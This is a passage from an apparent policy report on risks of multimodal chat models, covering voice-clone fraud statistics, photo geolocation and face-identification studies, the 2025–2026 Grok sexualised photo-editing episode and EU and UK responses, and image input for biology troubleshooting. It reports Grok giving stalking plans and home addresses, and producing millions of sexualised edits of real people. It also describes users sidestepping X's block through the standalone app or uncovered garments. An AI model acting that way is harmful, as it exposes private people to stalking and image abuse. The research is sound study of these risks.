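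The best comparison between AI and human speakers tested political persuasion rather than fraud. OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in the United States to see whether GPT-4o's speech could change their party preferences. The model's audio clips were 78 percent as effective as clips recorded by humans, and its live conversations were 65 percent as effective as conversations with humans. A week later, both AI effects had almost disappeared.

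This is evidence against live AI speech being unusually persuasive, though the model dates from 2024 and a scam needs to work only once, within minutes. Neither OpenAI's research nor the two scam studies compared the same deception in speech and in writing. To find out what speech adds, researchers would have to give one model the same goal and similar participants, and vary only whether it called or sent messages.

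Current voice models have more restrictions. Testers examined GPT-Live for scams and manipulation, and OpenAI's checks can end a call, but the company has not published a success rate for scams. According to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), the company's rules prohibit deception and require developers to tell people when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. A fraudster would ignore the disclosure requirement, so its value depends on how well OpenAI detects violations.

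### What the fraud figures count

The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, gives the first full-year American figures for AI-related fraud. Of about one million complaints in 2025, 22,364 mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. The table shows how much of the loss in several kinds of fraud came from these complaints.

| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share |
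|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All complaints | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. This figure, the one most closely tied to voice cloning, is about 0.6 percent of the AI-related losses and 0.02 percent of all losses.

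Cloned voices also appear in other categories. Fraudsters use them to impersonate executives and order payments, which the FBI counts as business email compromise, and investment scams use fake recordings of celebrities. A few large cases could change these totals. Fang and colleagues mention a British engineering company that lost $25 million to deepfakes, nearly as much as American businesses reported losing to AI-related email compromise in all of 2025.

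Victims can report AI only if they suspect it, and the FBI believes that many do not, so the true losses are probably higher. But even if distress scams cost 20 times the reported amount, the total of about $100 million would be only half a percent of all reported losses. Some victims may also blame AI when the impersonator was an ordinary human, which would inflate the figures. The FBI did not publish an AI category for earlier years, so the figures can't show a trend.

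The published data also do not show which tools the criminals used. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million, or 71 percent, of the AI-related losses. In these schemes, the FBI describes both text generators that keep up thousands of conversations and fake videos of trusted people. A chat model could write the conversations, but the videos need other software, and the data do not separate the losses from each.

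The evidence on cloned voices points mainly to services separate from chat models. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a recorded call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote. Barrington and colleagues recount that a political consultant paid a man $150 to make the recording, which he did with ElevenLabs. The call did not require a chat model that could listen or reply, and ChatGPT's preset voices would not have imitated Biden.

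Chat models matter more when the caller has to answer questions. They could let one criminal hold many conversations at once, which would increase the number of attempts even if each call were less persuasive than a human's. The FBI says the organised groups behind cryptocurrency investment scams now use trafficked people as forced labour, so automation would first compete with very cheap human callers. Its effect on total fraud depends on how many more people these groups would reach, which neither the experiments nor the complaint figures measure.

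## Identifying people and places from photographs and recordings

People could already use typed text for much of the fraud and hacking described so far. Typing is much less useful for identifying a stranger or working out where a photograph was taken, because the revealing details are in the picture or recording.

Georgia Tech (2026) gives an example from Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion of GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out the location of street scenes. In a photo of a road, a white house with a red roof suggested Spain or Portugal, and trees that looked like eucalyptus narrowed this to northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. The wide, flat signposts pointed to Galicia because they are common in Spain but not in Portugal. To get the same answer from a text-only model, a user would have to notice the signposts and mention their shape, whereas a user who can upload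 the photo only has to ask where the road is.

A face is even harder to put into words. No typed description would let a model pick one private person out of millions.

### Faces, name badges and face search

Suppose someone photographs a stranger at a conference and asks a chat model for the stranger's name. The model might recognise the face, though this is likely only if its training data included many labelled pictures of that person. It might instead read the stranger's name badge. A model with tools might send the photo to a face-search service, which compares the face with pictures collected from the web.

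Training a model not to recognise faces doesn't stop it from reading a badge that identifies someone in a photograph. Reading a badge takes the same ability as reading a menu, so developers can't remove that ability without making image upload much less useful. The training also makes no difference if a face-search service identifies the person instead.

The same is true of recordings. The sound of a voice can give a speaker away, but so can someone saying the speaker's name.

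### Refusals to recognise faces and voices

In 2023, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V would identify people in photos of celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees, who served as examples of less public people. The model refused more than 98 percent of the time, and its accuracy was zero.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by voice, with two exceptions. The model may name a speaker if the recording identifies them, and it may give the source of a famous quotation. If an ordinary person reads the opening of the Gettysburg Address, the model should answer "Abraham Lincoln". OpenAI reported in 2024 that correct refusals rose from 83 percent in an early version to 98 percent in the released one. Correct answers to permitted requests rose from 70 to 83 percent, so the released model still refused about one in six requests it should have answered.

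OpenAI has since replaced both models, so these results are weak evidence about its current products. They also measure willingness more than ability. *Face-Human-Bench* (2025) found that GPT-4V and GPT-4o were much worse at judging age and expression through Microsoft's Azure service than through OpenAI's own. In one reply, the model gave a blurred face as the reason. Microsoft may have blurred faces before the model received them, which would protect people even if the model failed to refuse.

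Open-weight models have no such protection, but they may not be very good at the task. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (2026) found them unreliable at matching faces in images taken with different kinds of camera.

### How precisely models locate photographs

OpenAI concluded in 2023 that GPT-4V could usually locate a photo no more precisely than the city. Newer models often do much better, especially those that reason step by step.

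For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photos with iPhones in California, including staged selfies and pictures of private homes. They asked models for the address and gave the same task to 268 people who had little experience of locating photos but could search the internet. California law treats a location within 1,850 feet (564 metres) as precise, so they also counted how often answers fell within that distance of the true location.

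| | Gave a usable address | Median error when it did | Within 564 m, all photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 81% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning | 16% | 3.4 km | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | 9% | 1.0 km | 3.3% |

The last column is the fairest comparison because it includes photos for which the model gave no usable address. GPT-5 located about three times as many photos this precisely as the human testers did. The medians make models that rarely answer look more accurate than they are. GPT-4o's median is only 0.4 km, probably because it answered mainly when the location was obvious.

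An answer within 564 metres can still be the wrong house, since a circle with that radius covers a square kilometre. The models also did worst on the most sensitive photos. Their success rate was about 11 percentage points lower for private homes than for people in public places, and another 3 points lower for people at home.

*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could locate 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world, after removing famous landmarks and other giveaways. The model listed visual clues, then used web search to help narrow the location from country to street. Gemini 3 Flash located 26 percent of the photos within 1 km and 58 percent within 25 km, with a median error of 9.2 km. The smaller GPT-5-mini located 17 and 48 percent, with a median error of 28.9 km. Each model cost less than 20 cents per photo. But 319 of the photos came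 from two older public collections, so the models may have learned some of them in training.

Blacking out a street sign may not be enough to hide where a photo was taken. When Shi and colleagues removed revealing details, GPT-5-mini still located 11 percent of the photos to within 1 km. Replacing a few of the details with false ones that pointed to another plausible place cut that share to 2.5 percent, but it also makes the posted picture slightly fake.

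### Comparison with experts and ordinary search

The best human players are still slightly better than models at identifying locations. In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) asked models and three leading GeoGuessr players to identify the country in street scenes. The players were right 90 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 88 percent for GPT-5. Casapu, one of the three players, believes only a handful of players can still beat some of the top models.

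Alan Ritter, another member of the team, disputes OpenAI's 2023 judgement that GPT-4V posed little risk of identifying precise locations. The team's test can't settle the dispute because it used later models and scored only whether they named the right country.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, compared 23 models with finalists in 42 world championship rounds. GeoGuessr awards up to 5,000 points for a guess, and Mao and colleagues estimate the score as:

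score = 5,000 × exp(−distance in km ÷ 1,492)

Claude Opus 4.8, the best model, averaged 4,352 points, equivalent to a miss of 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770 points (70 km). These distances are much larger than the medians above partly because a few very bad guesses pull down an average score. The finalists had a map but only one minute, whereas the models had no map but could take up to 40 steps to look around and move along the road. Opus 4.8 improved to the equivalent of about 110 km when it could look around but not move, so a single viewpoint was enough for it to do well.

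Few stalkers could get a champion's help, so the marginal risk depends more on how models compare with free search tools. In June 2025, the investigative group Bellingcat ran 500 location tests on chat models and Google Lens, a free image-search tool. According to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, OpenAI's o4-mini-high clearly performed best, but Google Lens beat most of the other models.

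Stalkers have also located people from photographs without chat models. Luo and colleagues cite a 2019 case in which a stalker used reflections in a Japanese singer's eyes in a selfie to find the singer's home. When the researchers recreated such photos with reflections in cars and glass, the models located only about 3.5 percent within 564 metres.

### Web search, captions and several photos

Web search helps with precise locations more than with broad ones. When asked a plain question without web search, GPT-5-mini located 7.6 percent of Shi and colleagues' photos within 1 km and 39.2 percent within 25 km. With web search, the figures were 11.1 and 37.5 percent. Telling it to list clues and narrow the location in stages raised them to 17.0 and 48.4 percent, so the method mattered more than web access.

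Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Where on Earth?*, found a similar pattern. Web search did not consistently help models name the country, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13.2 percent. At street level, scores rose by an average of 6.5 percent in relative terms, which would raise a score of 40 to about 43.

Mao and colleagues found that search raised the scores of 7 of 13 models on the championship rounds but only 4 of 13 on other locations. Search nearly doubled the score of Kimi K2.5, which had often declined to guess without it. Gemini 3.5 Flash used up its steps searching and scored zero in every championship round.

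Text posted with a photo can make the photo much easier to locate. In *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025), a test on Korean locations, the small model GPT-4.1-nano placed 3 percent of photos within 1 km of their true location from the image alone, and 22 percent when it also had captions with explicit place information. A text-only model could use such captions too, so image upload is only partly responsible when someone locates a social media post.

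Several photos of one place also give a model more clues to its location. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on three photos from the same post and found median errors of 2.2 km and 3.4 km, respectively. Both models answered every request. The published percentages suggest that the test included very few posts, so the exact distances mean little.

### Requests that suggest stalking

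Most leading chat models refuse when a user openly describes stalking. Grok did not in tests by the news site Futurism, whose *Action Plan* reports that Grok gave step-by-step instructions for stalking a former partner and planned how to follow a classmate around a campus. Bitdefender's *Privacy concerns raised* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI all declined the same prompts. In another test, Futurism typed in people's names, and Grok offered an address for nearly all of them, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined.

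These requests were typed, so they don't show whether the models would refuse to tell a stalker where a photo was taken. A stalker with a photo doesn't need to mention a motive. Luo and colleagues' basic question was "Where is it?", which a tourist might ask about a holiday picture. OpenAI told reporters that it had trained o3 and o4-mini to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, according to PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025). In Luo and colleagues' test, o3 still gave a usable address for 81 percent of the photos.

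A model could instead decide how much to reveal based on the picture. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, whether sharing information is acceptable depends on the setting as well as the kind of information. By this standard, a model could give the exact location of a famous monument but only a vague answer, or none, for someone's back garden.

Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* that models often reveal too much in sensitive settings. In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested four small open-weight models on the same photos, which people had labelled with the appropriate level of detail. The models gave a location that was too precise in 23 to 44 percent of their answers and too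 vague in 9 to 41 percent.

Adding a written privacy policy to the instructions made the models more cautious even where precision was harmless. For Llama-3.2-11B, the share of answers that were too precise fell from 41 to 24 percent, but the share that were too vague rose from 21 to 41 percent. Chen and colleagues then estimated the right level of detail from the model's internal state and adjusted that state while it was answering. This brought the two error rates to 28 and 18 percent, both below their original levels, so the model revealed less without becoming less useful.

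Even if a model interpreted a photo perfectly, it could not determine from the image who was asking, because the same photo of a front door could come from the homeowner or a stalker.

### What identified people in the smart-glasses demonstration

In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated I-XRAY, a system that could identify strangers through Meta's camera glasses. The glasses streamed video to a computer, where software picked out faces. A face-search service, PimEyes, found web pages with pictures of the same person. A language model then extracted the name and other details from those pages, and a people-search site supplied information such as a home address.

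In I-XRAY, PimEyes identified people from their faces. The language model saved its users the work of reading the pages, which a text-only model could also do. I-XRAY would still have worked if the chat model had refused to recognise any face. Preventing this kind of misuse would require restricting face search itself or access to the address databases.

### Describing faces to blind users

The case for refusing to identify anyone by their face is that a chat model can't check why the user wants to know. The person in the photo has not agreed to the search and may never find out. A wrong name could send a stalker or an angry crowd after someone else. A blanket refusal is also easier to test than a rule that depends on the user's reasons.

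OpenAI met a serious objection to restricting face analysis in 2023, while testing image input with Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind people. Testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of the people they met, people in social media posts and themselves, which is information sighted people get by looking around or into a mirror. One tester described how much it meant to receive descriptions of family members, including some who had died.

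OpenAI weighed these benefits against privacy, the laws on analysing faces and the risk of biased descriptions. As a compromise, it designed the service to describe faces and people without naming them. It also hoped to eventually find a way for blind users to identify people.

The comparison with sight is a stronger argument for letting a model describe people than for letting it identify them. Sighted people recognise only those they already know, whereas a model that could name any face would let every user identify strangers. But if the model only describes people, a blind user still cannot ask it to find a friend by name in a crowded room.

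A narrower exception could let users store labelled photos of friends and have the model recognise only those people. GPT-4o declined to do this in *MMPB* (2025), a test of personalised models, answering "Unknown" when asked whether a person from a labelled reference photo appeared in another picture. A stalker could store photos of a victim, so a developer offering this feature would need proof that each person had consented, as OpenAI requires for custom voices.

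## Editing photographs of real people: the Grok case of 2025–2026

If a chat model can edit pictures, a user can upload a holiday snapshot of someone they know and ask for a version in which that person wears less clothing. Training the model not to identify people from their faces does not prevent this harm, because the user already knows who the victim is.

The largest publicly counted case involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which at the time also owned the social network X. Grok has an account on X, where users write to it in posts and it replies publicly, attaching any picture it has made.

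### From the new feature to the block

On 29 December 2025, X introduced one-click photo editing, including for photos of real people, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users needed no skill with image software. Space Daily gives "put her in a bikini" as an example of a request, and the photo could be one a stranger had posted.

On 31 December, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. A New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. Many users asked Grok to remove the clothing of women and children. Some of the women were actresses,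 musicians or influencers, and others seemed to be ordinary users of X.

On 8 January, X limited image creation by the Grok account to users who paid for certain premium features. (The Independent dates this to 9 January, perhaps because of time zones.) The number of images fell considerably. On 14 January, X added technical restrictions on undressing people in photos. It said nobody could now use the account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

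### Two estimates of the sexualised images

Conger and colleagues and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, each estimated how many of the images were sexualised.

| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| All images posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 |
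| What they counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures containing women and another to judge whether the pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by eye. The Center, which also used AI, counted a picture as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, coated in fluid meant to look sexual, or in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, so Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count.

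The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the Center's calculation. The Center classed 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images, or 65 percent, as sexualised, which scales up to 3,002,712 on X as a whole. With a random sample of that size, the sampling error would be less than one percentage point. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on only 101 images. These scale up to about 23,000, but sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and it is often hard to judge age from a picture.

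The two totals conflict less than they seem to. The Independent reports that almost two million of the Center's three million images showed women, which is close to the Times figure. An earlier count is consistent with these figures. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January, examined more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53 percent of them. Of those images, 81 percent showed women, or about 43 percent of the full sample.

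Much less is known about how many people were harmed. The Center's estimate does not separate edited photographs from pictures Grok made from written descriptions, and the two models used for the Times tested only for women and sexual content. Some of the pictures may show invented people, or users who wanted to see themselves in a swimsuit. Others may be repeated edits of the same photo.

### What caused the surge?

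The existence of the editing feature does not explain the whole fourteenfold increase. The feature arrived two days before Musk's posts, so the baseline of 311,762 images already includes 29 and 30 December. Even if Grok had posted all those images on those two days, the average would have been 156,000 a day. The later average was three times that, so at least a threefold rise needs another explanation.

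The two totals also allow a rougher estimate of how daily output changed. The Center's count starts on 29 December and the Times count on 31 December, so the difference between them, 120,000 to 220,000 images, should be what Grok posted on 29 and 30 December. If so, daily output rose two- to eightfold when the feature arrived and another four- to eightfold after Musk's posts. Both totals are large and rounded, though, and an error of 2 percent in either would shift the difference by about 90,000 images.

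Musk's posts are the most obvious explanation for the later rise, since they showed a huge audience what the feature could do. Grok also published its pictures automatically, so every successful request advertised the feature to whoever saw the picture, and news coverage spread word of it too. On 6 January, X's head of product said that traffic had surged over four days, bringing the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, which could have been a cause of the traffic, a result of it, or both. The daily totals cannot separate these influences.

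The number of images dropped sharply after 8 January, when the Grok account stopped editing uploaded photos for free but continued to do so for paying users. The drop is useful evidence about the effect of cost, but some users may have moved to Grok's own app or website, where their pictures were private and nobody outside the company could count them.

### Undressing apps

Apps made mainly for "undressing" or "nudification" existed before Grok. The user uploads a photo of a clothed person, and the app returns a fake nude. Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the Times that these earlier tools never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform.

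Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which closed in 2025. At its peak in 2023 it hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. At its rate of 1.8 million images in nine days, Grok would have produced 43,000 in about five hours. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the forum's users made sexual deepfake videos, which took more work than a one-line request and were probably more explicit than many of Grok's swimsuit pictures.

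Undressing apps would be a fairer comparison, but they deliver their pictures privately. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that leading undressing sites drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026. Nobody knows how many of those visits produced a picture. If one in ten produced a single image, a share invented here for illustration, the sites would make about 1.1 million in nine days, the same order of magnitude as Grok at its peak. The public count alone therefore can't establish that Grok was worse than everything before it.

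Some people who used Grok to undress a classmate would otherwise have used an undressing site, so only part of the three million counts toward Grok's marginal risk. That part is probably large, because someone scrolling through X could try the feature on a photo already on the screen, whereas using an undressing site means finding one, saving the photo and uploading it.

Other website operators have noticed that removing such steps attracts users. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which put a link to an undressing app beside the politician's biography or portrait.

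Their headline result is that one in six women in the Parliament are depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, but this needs careful reading because "associated" is a broad term. They found manipulated sexual images still online for eight members, all women. For 37 members, the researchers could not find the material behind some of the search results, because it had been deleted or had perhaps never existed.

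### How much was due to photo upload?

Editing private people's photos required both image upload and image generation. Removing either would have prevented all of the harm from these edits, so it makes no sense to assign a share of it to each.

Upload matters less for famous people, whose faces a model may have learned from its training data. AI Forensics found public figures in 6 percent of the images. A text-only request might have produced some of those and could certainly have produced pictures of people who don't exist. But without an upload, Grok could not have produced a likeness of a woman whose only online photos were on her own X account.

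Users made millions of images in nine days mostly because the feature was free, took one short sentence to use and suddenly had wide attention. The combination of upload and image generation does not explain the scale by itself, since both were in place on 29 December and undressing sites had offered similar combinations for years. The number of images rose after Musk's posts and fell after the paywall, which supports this explanation, though neither was a controlled experiment.

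Public posting probably increased the number of images by encouraging imitation. To measure by how much, researchers would need daily totals of private images from the Grok app over the same weeks, which only the company has. The effect of public posting on each victim is clearer. A fake nude on someone's private computer is an abuse that the victim may never learn about. Grok published its pictures on the network where many of the victims were active, in front of people who might know them. One woman found a sexualised picture of herself there on 5 January and demanded that it be deleted.

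Closing the image upload channel would have prevented the abuse of private people's photos on Grok, but it would also have stopped users from asking about a photo of a menu or a broken bicycle. Blocking sexualised edits of real people could in principle prevent the same harm with much less disruption to other users. X tried roughly this on 14 January.

### Why the restrictions leaked

The paywall reduced the number of images but did not change what subscribers could make. Payment can make a user easier to trace, but it does not show that the person in the photo agreed to the edit.

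A more basic problem was that X had restricted only the Grok account. Conger and colleagues found that the Grok app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. A user blocked on X could open the app and try the same photo there. That takes a minute or two, which would discourage people acting on impulse but hardly anyone who was determined. Checking the finished picture wherever Grok makes one would close this gap.

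The January rule left a smaller gap. It covered particular garments, so users could try similar ones that it didn't cover. In the following week, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on 15 January, a day after the block. It also reports that the standalone app was still undressing real people.

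There is little later evidence. In June, Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* stated that Grok still hosted and generated sexualised deepfakes of famous women. This shows that the safeguards still had gaps five months on, but it does not show how often they failed. A proper test would put a fixed set of requests to the X account, the app and the website, and repeat them after every change.

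Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, may have such data. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*, Ofcom's researchers planned to examine X and Grok in February and March 2026, using Ofcom-managed accounts and devices. Ofcom's October update on the case gives no results from this audit.

### The British investigation

Ofcom (2026) contacted X about the images on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It welcomed X's announcement of a block but kept the case open. Governments in India, Malaysia and the United States also started investigations, and several countries banned Grok. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* also reports inquiries by California and by Britain's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law.

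The British case was still undecided in the autumn. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, says the regulator has narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people in the UK from illegal content. These include assessing the risk of intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, taking proportionate steps to prevent them, and removing such material quickly.

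Ofcom has set aside the question of whether X met its separate duties to protect children from content such as pornography, without reaching a finding. It had discovered that accounts not verified as belonging to adults could sometimes open age-restricted pornography on X, and X fixed the flaw. The flaw was not directly connected to the reports about Grok, so the fix is not evidence that Grok's image safeguards improved.

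If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let the company respond. It can then fine the company up to £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious continuing cases, it can ask a court to order payment companies or advertisers to withdraw from the site, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom aims to publish another update before the end of 2026.

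Ofcom's investigation covers X under the Online Safety Act, which is harder to apply to private pictures made in the Grok app. The law firm Katten explains in *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* that the Act treats an AI-made picture shared on a social network the same as one made by a human. A chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. An app that makes sexual images fails the last condition, so it would not be exempt on this ground. But a duty designed to stop pictures from spreading on a social network does little about pictures that only one person sees.

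### The EU ban

The European Union has gone further and banned the tools. Eunews reports that the European Parliament said in mid-January, during the Grok affair, that it would seek a ban, and that two of its committees backed one on 18 March by 101 votes to 9. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, companies may no longer sell or operate AI systems in the EU that generate sexually explicit or intimate content without consent, or child sexual abuse material.

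The details are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act. A company breaks the rule if it supplies a system intended for making such material, which covers the ordinary undressing app. It also breaks the rule if two things are true of a system with some other purpose:

- The system's design makes such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification.
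- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people have observed or reported.

The rule for systems with another purpose can apply to a general chat model that edits photos. It does not require the developer to remove image upload, or even the technical ability to produce nudity. The possible safeguards listed in the regulation include refusal training, filters on requests and results, usage restrictions and abuse detection, and the standard for them is the state of the art. A developer must also allow for foreseeable attempts to get around them. Organisations that use somebody else's system break the ban only if they use it to make the prohibited material.

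The EU's ban on intimate images of adults is narrower than people might expect from the public argument about Grok. It covers realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. It expressly excludes partly nude pictures where the intimate parts are covered. A request to "put her in a bikini" would therefore usually fall outside the ban, although a very small bikini might not, because the list of intimate parts includes exposed buttocks. The Center's three million images include people in ordinary swimwear, so an unknown and possibly large share of them would be legal under this ban. X's own rule of 14 January is stricter on this point.

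The regulation does not prevent prosecution for such pictures under other laws that may apply. The definition is also narrow for a practical reason. Clothing shops offer tools that show customers how a swimsuit would look on them, and the regulation is explicitly not meant to forbid try-on applications.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to keep undressing apps from spreading through their services. Going through these companies may be more effective than pursuing each app, since most users find the apps through app stores and search engines. Shultz and colleagues point out that much of the harm occurs on small websites, often based outside the EU, and recommend extending legal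 duties to payment companies, web hosts and the firms that register site names.

On the afternoon of 2 December, the first day of the ban, nine of the ten leading undressing sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU. The tenth, which was governed by Estonian law, appeared to be gone. Such an early check is weak evidence of how the ban will work once authorities have had time to act, and the Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

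## Laboratory help from photographs: the evidence from biology

A photograph taken in a laboratory could show a model what a beginner has done wrong. This differs from the Grok case, where the uploaded photograph became part of the harm.

Developers worry that chat models could help untrained people make biological weapons. One obstacle for such people is their lack of tacit knowledge, which *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) defines as skills and insights that people have but find difficult to document or teach. A beginner may notice that a sample looks odd without knowing which detail matters, and so can't describe the problem in a typed question. A model might recognise the problem from a photo. If so, a model that accepts photos could help beginners more than one that accepts only text.

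Jia and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without it, recognising common failures takes weeks to months, and diagnosing unfamiliar ones takes years. A photo can't train someone's hands, so image upload should help mostly with recognising failures. Live video might also help with technique, because the model could point out a mistake as it happens.

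Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are a weak barrier because many students and amateurs acquire them. If they are right, help from photos would mainly save beginners time on skills they could have learned anyway.

### OpenAI's judgement in 2023

When OpenAI prepared to release image input for GPT-4 in 2023, weapons were not a key focus of its new tests. OpenAI relied on its existing assessment of GPT-4, saying in a footnote to the system card that image input "does not meaningfully alter" the model's capabilities in these areas. It gave no measurements to support this.

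The judgement was reasonable for GPT-4V, which was unreliable with scientific images. It could extract complex information from diagrams, but it sometimes merged neighbouring labels into terms that don't exist, or overlooked mathematical symbols. It misidentified fentanyl and cocaine from drawings of their chemical structures, and it could make factual errors in an authoritative tone. A beginner who relied on it to interpret a failed experiment could easily have ended up worse off.

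That reasoning does not carry over to models that interpret images well. For them, the effect of image input has to be measured.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known test of practical laboratory knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of how well a model can help people troubleshoot virology experiments, developed by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety as part of a set of tests. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. A question can have more than one correct answer, so guessing works less well than in an ordinary multiple-choice test.

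The full test has 279 questions, and 172 (62 percent) require an image. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model called Beam, covers only the other 107. Beam was among the highest-performing models on those questions. Its developers caution that the result does not extend to the full test, so it can't show how well Beam would have handled the image questions.

In early 2025, an earlier model, OpenAI's o3, outperformed 94 percent of virologists on the test's questions in their own specialities, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

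OpenAI uses a related set of 350 unpublished questions from SecureBio, which it describes as a test of troubleshooting "in a multimodal setting". The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model tested scored above the human average of 40 percent and that o3 scored highest. The two gpt-oss models accept only text, so whatever they received in place of the pictures, they beat that average without image input. A high score on a test that includes images is therefore weak evidence that a model benefits much from them.

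Separate scores for image and text questions wouldn't show what images add, because the two groups contain different questions. A better test would give the same model each image question in two forms, one with the picture and one with a beginner's written description of it. The difference in scores would show how much the beginner's description left out. A third form, with an expert's description, would show whether words could replace the picture.

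The choice of test pictures would also matter. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) points out that everyday laboratory work involves ambiguous images, which tests that use pictures from scientific papers may miss. A beginner's phone photo is probably harder to interpret than a picture a scientist chose for publication.

Models do help beginners answer biology questions on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) as those with only the internet on eight biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. But nobody in that study had to carry out an experiment.

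### The Active Site trial

The largest test of whether such help carries over to a real laboratory comes from Active Site, a research non-profit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

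The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate software that blocks dangerous biology requests in public products. The results are therefore closer to what the models could do than to what an ordinary user could have got from them.

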